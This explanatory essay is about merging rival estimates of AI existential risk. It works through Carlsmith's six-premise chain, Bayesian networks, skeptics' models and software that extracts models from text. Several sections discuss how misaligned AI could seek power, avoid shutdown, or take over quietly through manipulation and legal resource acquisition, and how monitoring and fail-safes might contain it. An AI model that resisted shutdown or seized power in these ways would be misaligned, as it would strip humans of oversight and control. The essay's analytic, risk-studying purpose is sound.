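# Reconciling AI catastrophe models that use different variables and causal stories

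## What the rival models are and what it means to combine them

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) express their worry about it as the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Insiders call this probability p(doom), and their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The remaining differences are harder to resolve, because each estimate depends on a picture of how AI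 will develop and what could go wrong or right along the way, and those pictures include different factors.

For years, mostly specialists argued about this. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that lawmakers and investors now ask about the odds too.

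Suppose one of those lawmakers asks an analyst for a single figure, and the analyst has two estimates. One author multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about 5%. The other used none of those steps and arrived at a figure close to zero by reasoning from other things, such as how slowly new technology tends to spread through an economy. It is not obvious what an average of the two would estimate, or why either author should believe it, even though it would be quick to calculate and would look respectable in a briefing.

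### Carlsmith's six premises

The 5% is a real estimate that Joseph Carlsmith made while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and published in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that AI systems beyond human control will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The question deliberately leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves and AI failures in which no system seeks power.

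Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan as agents, making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

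| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
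| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the reduction in the final probability. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from the end of human control. He hardly defended the 65% for premise 1. It came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on work by colleagues, and he invited readers to substitute their own forecasts.

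He did not put much trust in the product. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also treated 5% as a lower bound, even for the narrow question, because AI could take power without all six premises being true. For example, a system that falls short of the APS definition might do it. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

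An appendix to the report condenses the same argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.55%, which Carlsmith also rounds to 5%. The short version should be at least as probable as the long one, because it drops one requirement (the strong incentives) and keeps the rest, but it comes out half a percentage point lower. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty he admits to, but it illustrates how people estimate such probabilities one at a time, with nothing to ensure that they are consistent.

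In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his total to above 10%, without changing the six original numbers. Most recently, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote of a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" that the technology AI companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species. He gave no exact figure, end date or breakdown into steps. Plotting the three statements as one rising line would be a mistake, because the 2025 event is broader than the 2021 event. The 2021 numbers are still the useful ones for studying how to combine models, because anyone can see where each of them enters the calculation.

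### Chains, graphs and averages

Every number in the table after the first is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the supposition that something else is true. The rule for multiplying them is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For Carlsmith's first two premises, the rule gives 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. A *chain estimate* is a risk estimate that applies the rule to a series of steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

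People easily misread conditional probabilities, such as Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5. He gave a 40% chance that AI would disempower humanity if premises 1 to 4 were true, and a 13.5% chance that those premises were all true, so his overall probability of disempowerment was about 5%. A critic who calls disempowerment "maybe a 5% event" therefore agrees with him. To dispute the 40%, a critic has to imagine that the trillion dollars of damage has already happened and estimate the chance of disempowerment from there, which is hard. Carlsmith himself worried that people fail to absorb the earlier premises before judging the later ones, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

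A chain is a simple case of a *Bayesian network*, which is a graph of variables joined by arrows without loops, with a probability for each variable given the variables that point to it. A *variable*, or node, is any quantity or proposition that the model represents. A small example, with invented numbers, has three variables: whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) is hard, whether a serious warning incident occurs, and whether a catastrophe occurs. One arrow runs from "hard" to "incident" and another from "hard" to "catastrophe".

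- The probability that alignment is hard is 40%.
- If it is hard, an incident has a probability of 60% and a catastrophe 20%.
- If it is not hard, an incident has a probability of 10% and a catastrophe 1%.

The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 8.6%. If an incident happens, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 40% to 80%, because incidents are much more common when it is hard. The probability of catastrophe then rises to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 16.2%.

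The same network illustrates *conditional independence*. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. If researchers establish that alignment is hard without relying on an incident, the probability of catastrophe becomes 20%. It stays at 20% whether or not an incident occurs, because the incident mattered only as evidence about how hard alignment is. The graph represents this by having no arrow between "incident" and "catastrophe". A missing arrow is easy to overlook, but it is also a claim about the world.

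A *linear pool* is a weighted average of several people's probabilities for the same event, and it requires no graph. If Carlsmith's 5.1% and a skeptic's 0.1% get equal weight, the pool is 2.6%. If Carlsmith gets four fifths of the weight, it is 4.1%. The method is convenient because it doesn't use anyone's reasons. But the probabilities must be for the same event, and in this field they often aren't. The skeptic's 0.1% may cover extinction by any route this century, while Carlsmith's 5.1% covers disempowerment by one route before 2070.

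Estimates also differ in whether they start from the steps of a causal story (the *inside view*) or from how often similar things have happened (the *outside view*). A builder who adds up the weeks that each job in a kitchen renovation should take is using the inside view. A neighbour who doesn't know how the work is done can still use the outside view, by expecting a two-month delay because every renovation on the street ran two months late.

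Carlsmith's six premises are an inside view, but he also listed two outside-view doubts. He thought detailed visions of the future of this general type mostly turn out wrong, and he had discussed the subject mostly with people who already worried about it. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a quantitative model that builds on his chain of premises, and discussants there suggested giving outside considerations as much weight as the model's output. If the model gave 5% and the outside figure were 1%, equal weights would give 3%.

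Carlsmith says he tried, "hazily", to work his outside-view doubts into his six probabilities. If an analyst averages his resulting 5% estimate with that of a skeptic who relies on the same doubts, those doubts count twice.

*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which variables and arrows a model should have, as opposed to the numbers in it. Suppose there are three independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, because all three would have to fail. If safety needs all three to work, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%, even though each safeguard's chance of working is the same.

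In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's report frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the more natural question is whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought the report's framing could bias Carlsmith and his readers toward risk estimates that are too low. Lifland's reframing would change what has to happen for things to go well. Changing the number of steps in the argument is a smaller change. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides recognizably the same argument into four parts (preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences) and keeps the same causal story.

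### Disagreement over numbers, arrows and variables

Two people with different estimates may disagree about a number in a model they share, about which variables affect which others, or about which variables exist.

Rohin Shah's disagreement with Carlsmith was over numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah put his own probabilities into the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then revised to about 4%. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more hopeful about remedies. Disagreements over numbers can be much larger. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers of Carlsmith's report ended up about six orders of magnitude apart within the same framework. Even then, two people who share the framework can go down the table, find the row where their numbers differ, and argue about that row.

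Disagreement over an arrow is different in kind, because it can change whether the same evidence raises or lowers an estimate of risk. In the small network, a warning incident was only evidence of higher risk. Carlsmith thought that serious incidents might set off product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that these could be enough to avert catastrophe. Someone who believes this will draw an arrow from "incident" to "catastrophe". If an incident frightens people into caution and so cuts the probability of catastrophe when alignment is hard from 20% to 5%, and every other number stays the same, the overall risk is 5.0%, and it falls to 4.2% after an incident. Without the arrow, an incident nearly doubles the risk. Two people who hold these two networks could therefore read the same news report and revise their estimates in opposite directions, and an average of their starting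 estimates would not reveal this.

Philosophical objections can also challenge a causal link in a model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has adequately defended the link from having goals to seeking power, on which the whole causal chain depends.

The arrows in a causal model matter most to people who have to act. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) consider a policymaker who consults several experts to choose an intervention. They point out that she needs to know what depends on what, as well as the experts' probabilities. For example, a government deciding whether to make companies report AI incidents has to know whether people become more careful when incidents are made public, and it learns little from hearing that the overall risk is 5% or 8.6%.

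Experts can also disagree over which variables exist. This can be quite benign, as in an example from Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*. A scientist asks two experts when a certain chemical reaction occurs. The first studies the reaction itself. She knows that the two reactants, A and B, must add up to at least 9 units in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot ones, but she has not considered that temperature affects the amount of B. The second studies how B forms. He knows that freezing adds 2 units of it, but he thinks the reaction needs 5 units in total at any temperature.

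Suppose it is freezing, the scientist supplies 4 units of A, and there is enough raw material for 3 units of B. The reaction expert adds 4 and 3, gets 7, and predicts no reaction. Her colleague adds 4 and 5, gets 9, and predicts a reaction. It is sensible to combine his amount of B with her threshold. The total of 9 units then meets her threshold of 9, so the reaction occurs.

Friedenberg and Halpern turn this into a general test. For each variable, the combined model uses the account of the expert who considered every influence the other expert considered, and whose model can also explain what the other observed. The reaction expert passes this test for the threshold because her rule for cool conditions is the same as the rule for all conditions given by her colleague, who had not looked at the cold. The earlier method of Alrajeh and colleagues is stricter. It lets experts differ in how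 much detail they give, but treats their models as incompatible if they contradict each other about the causes of a shared variable. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 2014 proof by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no procedure for merging causal models can satisfy every condition on a list of desirable ones.

The chemistry example works because nobody in it objects to including temperature. Each expert left it out of one equation through inattention and would add it once a colleague explained. People who disagree about AI catastrophe are often harder to reconcile because they have considered a variable and rejected it. A skeptic may have read Carlsmith carefully and concluded that "APS system" bundles together abilities that will not arrive together, so that premises 2 to 6 describe something that will never exist in that form. Meanwhile, Carlsmith's table has no row for the things her own estimate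 depends on, such as how fast businesses adopt new technology. Each side sees at least one *missing variable* in the other's model, and usually several. The final number is the only one both models estimate, so the two sides cannot trace their disagreement about it to any particular row.

This is the hardest of the three disagreements to deal with, and the one that concerns the analyst with the two estimates. Pooling the final figures is always possible, but it passes over the disagreement. The alternative is to try for a *merged model*, one graph meant to hold the arguments of people who began with different models, and to find out how far that can go. The work runs roughly in this order:

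1. Write down each side's model in its own terms, and work out which variables in one correspond to variables in the other.
2. Build one graph with room for both arguments.
3. Get probabilities for it, including from people who reject some of its steps.
4. Combine the probabilities, and ask whether either side would accept the result.
5. Change the shape of the graph and see how far the answer moves.
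6. Where the merged model fails, look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question, that both sides can recognize as such.
7. Report what came out, including the disagreement that remains, to the person who has to make a decision.

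## Writing out each side's model and matching the variables

Carlsmith published his argument as a numbered list with a probability beside each item, so his model is easy to copy out. Skeptics rarely do this and instead write essays, talks and philosophy papers. Anyone comparing their models with his first has to infer the variables and causal links, and may add some the skeptic didn't intend.

### From prose to variables and arrows

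The easiest place to start is the outcome the author is estimating and the date by which it would have to happen. The analyst then works backward, listing everything that the author thinks could turn out more than one way and that would affect the outcome. Each item becomes a variable, defined precisely enough that two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it has happened. "Society adapts to AI" is too vague, but "Most American hospitals let AI systems prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval" is precise enough, even if it seems unlikely.

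To draw the arrows, the analyst takes the variables in pairs and asks whether the author would expect the second to change if someone changed only the first. Words such as "because" help, but people also use "because" to introduce evidence. For example, someone who says alignment must be hard because incidents keep happening thinks the difficulty causes the incidents, so the arrow runs from difficulty to incidents.

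Authors also leave out premises that seem obvious to them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI, and found that 76% of the guests' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Definitions and value judgments went unstated about 40% of the time, compared with less than 10% for claims about current facts. An analyst often has to add such premises to complete the argument, so she should mark them as her own guesses and, where possible, check them with the author.

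### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out their model in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They are skeptical of catastrophe and superintelligence, but they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most work.

Their central claim is that a long causal chain separates an advance in AI from its effects on society. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to make the full benefit possible. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of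 American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are old, but the difference between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it still matters.

As a graph, this is a chain from methods to products to adoption to adaptation, with benefits and harms at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor's account also includes an arrow from adoption back to products, because products improve as people use them. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop like this. The usual remedy is to give every variable a date, so that adoption in 2026 affects products in 2027, which affect adoption in 2027. This removes the loop but multiplies the number of variables.

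Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument about loss of control. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how much it can change in the world). People can limit the power without limiting the capability, through measures such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and giving each system only the permissions its task requires. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard. They point out that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

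The graph therefore needs an arrow from slow adoption to control and another from control to catastrophe, rather than a single arrow from "slow adoption" to "low risk". If AI takes forty years to spread, as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, that takes us to 2062, which is still inside Carlsmith's window. Slow adoption would then lower his figure only to the extent that people use the extra time to get better at control.

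Misuse needs its own branch because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The risk from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover from them.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median outcome without a catastrophe is compatible with any probability of catastrophe below 50%, including Carlsmith's 5%. Their confidence about control suggests a much lower figure, but any specific number an analyst assigned to them, such as 0.1%, would be the analyst's own guess.

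### Base rates and failed predictions

Some skeptics have no rival causal story. They may find no particular flaw in Carlsmith's premises but still think that long, abstract arguments about the future usually go wrong somewhere. Their model has a variable for the class of claims this argument belongs to, another for the rate at which claims in that class come true, and an arrow from that rate to the answer.

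Nearly everything depends on the choice of class. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next prediction comes true, after *s* successes in *n* attempts, is Laplace's rule of succession:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose an analyst collects 60 past predictions that some technology would cause a global disaster, none of which came true. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such prediction a 1/62, or 1.6%, chance of coming true. Another analyst collects 60 forecasts of what AI would be able to do, of which 30 came true, and gets 31/62, or 50%. (Both collections are invented.) Predictions of human extinction are also hard to use as a reference class, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

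Real forecasts are hard to score too. Narayanan's slides on the essay include a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said people should stop training them. His forecast contained a claim about capability and a claim about jobs. The claim about jobs looks wrong, since radiology is now projected to grow for decades. But Narayanan notes that this growth doesn't seem to come from any identified capability at which radiologists beat AI, so it is little evidence about whether the capability claim was right.

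The same split appears in Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate and his social ones wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. If that pattern is general, a skeptic should not discount all six of Carlsmith's premises equally. Whether anyone can build APS systems is mostly a technical question, while the later premises depend heavily on how people and institutions respond.

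Social forecasts err in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive, whereas AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. That record is better evidence for wide uncertainty about social effects than for a low estimate of risk.

### Thorstad and the strength of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things along the way, such as money or power. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks people use this label for claims of very different strength:

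- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he expects to be paid for his work, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on something like the strongest of the three claims, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly established the weakest. He attacks the support for premises 3 and 4, which concern the difficulty of alignment and power-seeking by deployed systems, and leaves the rest to other critics.

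One defense of the strong claim starts from misalignment. Training can reward the wrong thing or instill a goal that fails in new surroundings, as when researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it learned to hoard the keys. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but a system that gives slightly too much weight to green tea is also misaligned and threatens nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or pursue another goal so strongly that disempowerment hardly mattered. He thinks systems that learn from vast amounts of human text are unlikely to turn out this way. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about how agents behave during tasks, since a system can give the right answer in conversation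 and still behave badly halfway through a long task.

Another defense is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain class of decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor keeping options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. In a simplified example, an agent can choose shutdown, outcome A or outcome B, and there are six ways to assign them the rewards 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the agent would avoid it in 99% of the assignments.

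Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that the number of other possible assignments doesn't show how likely training is to produce them. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would also make her a criminal, because she has more criminal acts available to her than kind ones. He also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If we replace shutdown in the toy version with ten harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep, a harmless state gets the highest of twelve distinct rewards in ten cases out of twelve, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose a harmless state.

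To write this down as a model, we need a variable for how severely a system is misaligned. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that deployed systems will be misaligned in some way and, if they are, 5% likely that the misalignment will be severe. The probability of severe misalignment is then 4.5%. A worried colleague who says "misalignment is nearly certain" and a skeptic who says "dangerous misalignment is unlikely" could both hold this view. These numbers are invented, because Thorstad offers none. He argues that nobody has established the strong claim, which could still be true.

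Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's argument can mislead an analyst because it gives the six premises short names and, as he says in a footnote, treats them as unconditional claims. Someone with Carlsmith's beliefs would give "Disempowerment" a probability of 5.4% in Thorstad's version but 40% in the original, where each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. An analyst who multiplied Carlsmith's unconditional probabilities would get 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.208 × 0.135 × 0.054 × 0.051, or about 0.003%, which is roughly 2,000 times too low.

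### A test for each apparent gap

Once the models are written out, the analyst can compare them and look for variables that seem to be missing from one of them. An apparent gap can turn out to be any of five things, and asking the model's owner will usually identify which.

| The variable is... | Question to ask | Can translation close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a different outcome or date | What would you have to see, and by when, to say that it had happened? | Often, but both sides have to make new estimates |
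| Present under another name | Can you describe a case where one of these is true and the other false? | Yes, if nobody can |
| Split differently | Can we build both variables from the same smaller pieces? | Yes, but someone has to estimate the pieces |
| Present but near zero | Suppose it happened anyway. What would you expect next? | It doesn't need translating: the two sides disagree over a number |
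| Absent | The same question, to which the owner has no answer | No |

It is best to match the outcome and the date first, because a mismatch in either affects everything else. Converting an estimate from one date to another always requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Spreading Carlsmith's 5.1% evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 puts about two percentage points before 2040, but the risk can hardly be even, since nobody can lose control of APS systems before they exist. It is safer to ask the forecaster for a new estimate than to convert the old one.

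Applied to the three skeptical positions, the test gives roughly the following.

| Skeptic's variable | Nearest thing in Carlsmith's table | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| How fast organizations adopt AI | Nothing | Absent |
| AI that out-persuades trained people | One of the abilities that could make a system APS (premise 1) | Near zero |
| Monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions | People's efforts to correct failures (premises 4 and 5) | Another name, roughly |
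| Power, as distinct from capability | Partly the definition of APS, partly premise 5 | Split differently |
| How severely a system is misaligned | Parts of premises 3, 4 and 5 | Split differently |
| How often arguments like this one are right | A little in every row | Split differently |
| Harm by people who use AI as a weapon | Outside the question | Different outcome |

Persuasion counts as "near zero" because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They understand the possibility and could say what would follow if it happened. The match between monitoring and correction is only rough, because fail-safes are supposed to be in place before anything goes wrong, whereas much of the correction Carlsmith has in mind happens afterwards.

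Narayanan and Kapoor's model has gaps too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, have pressed them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are a meaningful exercise only within the other side's worldview. Their model doesn't extend to the transformed world of 2045, which is different from giving that world a low probability. The variable is absent, so rewording the question won't produce an answer.

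Two sides can also use the same word for different things. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make the human brain the best possible forecaster. He was thinking of the brain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI tools, as part of human ability. "Diffusion" is even more confusing, because two skeptics can rely on opposite values of it. One of the premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted from Yann LeCun's interview is that breakthroughs will spread *quickly* through the tech industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to come partly from the *slow* spread of AI through the rest of the economy. An analyst who gave "the skeptics" a single "speed of diffusion" variable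 would have them contradicting each other, when both could be right.

Some disagreements don't belong in the graph. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Two are about variables (whether advanced AI will spread slowly and whether progress has strict speed limits), one is about an arrow (whether control suffices without alignment), and one is about a definition (whether "superintelligence" means anything). The other two are rules for making decisions, that policymakers should give "speculative" risks low priority and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that are too far off. Two people could agree on every probability in the graph and still dispute these rules.

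### AGI, transformative AI and APS systems

Definitions cause trouble even among people who broadly agree. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which is building a graph of the main arguments about AI risk, based a quantitative model on Carlsmith's premises. At a 2023 workshop on that model, participants found that three common terms for advanced AI don't refer to the same thing.

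| Term | What it measures | A case that could meet this definition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Human-level results on a broad enough set of tests | A system that matches people at every task needing less than a minute's thought, but can't carry out a long plan |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | Effect on the world: very rapid economic growth or great destruction | Thousands of specialized systems that together speed up the economy, none of which plans anything |
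| APS system | Planning, strategic awareness and superiority at some tasks that bring power | A system that is excellent at hacking and long-range strategy and poor at most other work, which its owner keeps in a laboratory |

Researchers disagree about the order in which AGI, APS systems and transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI first and transformative AI last, with APS systems arriving between them or together with transformative AI. They disagree partly because each definition contains assumptions about things other than AI. The date of transformative AI, for example, depends on how fast the economy can absorb new technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can do so quickly. They could therefore accept an early date for AGI and a very late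 one for transformative AI without changing their views.

This matters because most published forecasts concern AGI, while Carlsmith's first premise concerns APS systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters thought 95% likely by 2040. The question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. If an analyst replaces the 65% in Carlsmith's first row with that 95% and leaves the other rows alone, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. But if parity by 2040 has only a 60% chance of leading to APS systems by 2070, and APS systems never appear without parity, the first row becomes 57% and the total falls to 4.5%. The same forecast can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on how likely parity is to lead to APS systems, which nobody has measured.

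The workshop participants wanted to break "advanced capabilities" into abilities that people could test separately, such as hacking, economic manipulation and propaganda. The order in which abilities arrive may also matter. Systems that understand their situation before they can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation, which people would catch and treat as a warning. If raw capability comes first, a system without much understanding of the world might still do one extremely dangerous thing, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon.

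Premise 4, in which power-seeking systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage, was a poor fit for some of the takeover stories participants discussed. In one story, people delegate more and more power to a system that appears aligned, and it acquires resources by entirely legal means. Another is a quiet coup that works mostly through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither requires a trillion dollars of damage along the way, and a very fast takeover might leave no time to count it. Participants also asked whether money spent on defense should count toward the trillion.

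This can make the calculated risk far too low. Someone might think that misaligned systems, if people deploy them, have a 30% chance of taking over, always quietly and without causing a trillion dollars of damage. She would have to give premise 4 a probability close to zero, so her total risk in the table would also be close to zero. Carlsmith allowed an extra percentage point or two for routes that don't meet all his premises, but that is far too little to reflect her view. Crossing the damage threshold is a sign of only some kinds of takeover, so the graph should treat it as one possible route to disempowerment.

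A subtler problem with premise 3 is that the participants took "alignment is hard" to imply that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned. That leaves open whether other APS systems are aligned and could help with defense. Anyone estimating premise 4 therefore has to average over worlds with aligned defenders, worlds with strong responses to earlier warnings, and worlds where a misaligned system appears without warning. Several participants proposed splitting premise 3 into how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

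### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

One way to find such mismatches is to ask people what they mean before asking them for probabilities. David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble designed interviews for MTAIR around card sorting, a method borrowed from sociology and anthropology. The participant gets a set of cards, each with a term from AI safety, and sorts them into whatever groups seem useful. Participants can add cards for missing terms and duplicate a card that belongs in several groups. As they sort, the interviewer asks why two cards go together, how they understand a term, and whether others in the field would agree.

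Asking when AGI will arrive assumes that AGI is a sensible category. Card sorting lets a skeptic put "AGI" in a pile of ideas she considers confused, or create a card for "adoption by businesses" and place it in the middle of the table. It should also reduce a bias in who answers. People who don't already worry about AI risk often can't usefully answer questions built on the field's contested terms, so conventional surveys collect answers mostly from those who do.

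The results are hard to use, however. When the team described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had found no good way to summarize a session except in a long prose discussion. The method can show that two people divide the subject differently, but someone still has to turn the piles into variables.

### Extracting models with software

Interviews take time, and many of the people whose models matter are busy or unwilling. Valentin Jakob Meyer tried to get the models from their writings instead. His thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network.

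AMTAIR first has a language model list the variables and arrows as an indented outline, which a person can correct. It then generates a question for every probability the graph needs, and the language model answers from the text or infers a value where the text gives none. The number of questions grows quickly, because a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of those causes. AMTAIR produced 23 variables, 29 arrows and more than 100 questions from Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith gave one probability for each of his six premises, so most of the probabilities in the network can't have come from him.

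The published excerpt from that network contains an error. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and existential catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. The overall probability of catastrophe should therefore be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the excerpt lists it as 5%. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, and the figure for disempowerment should be 5.4%. The thesis's textbook example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar error. Its table swaps the overall probabilities of the sprinkler, which should be 32%, and the wet grass, which should be about 45%. Anyone who uses such a tool should recompute each variable's probability from its causes, which would have caught both errors.

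To see how far careful readers agree, Meyer had two people independently extract a network from a different paper, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, about near-term AI and existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the central variables and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since a reasonable person could read the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" as a probability anywhere from 40% to 70%. Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. Meyer leaves a thorough validation to future work, so nobody yet knows how often the software's arrows are right.

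AMTAIR has particular trouble with links that an author implies without stating. For example, a sentence might say that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR may record the claims about alignment and incentives but miss the connection between them. Meyer found that some failures were informative, because the text was ambiguous about whether one claim supported another. That is a good reason to run the software several times on the same text and read closely wherever the outlines differ.

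Skeptics' texts carry a further risk, because AMTAIR fills in missing probabilities by assuming as little information as possible. For a yes-or-no variable with nothing else to go on, that means 50%. A skeptic who considered six steps too implausible to put numbers on would be assigned 50% for each, and a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. The outline from the first pass is a useful draft of a skeptic's model, but the numbers should come from the skeptic.

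Koçak and colleagues use similar software to find out what kind of premise people disagree about. The original December 2025 version of their study sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The September 2026 revision separates forecasts from current facts and calls the moral premises "evaluative". Two language models independently extract the chain of premises behind each conclusion, and a third reconciles their versions. The same three models then compare optimists' chains with pessimists' to find incompatible claims about the same proposition. They also mark as roots the conflicts that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

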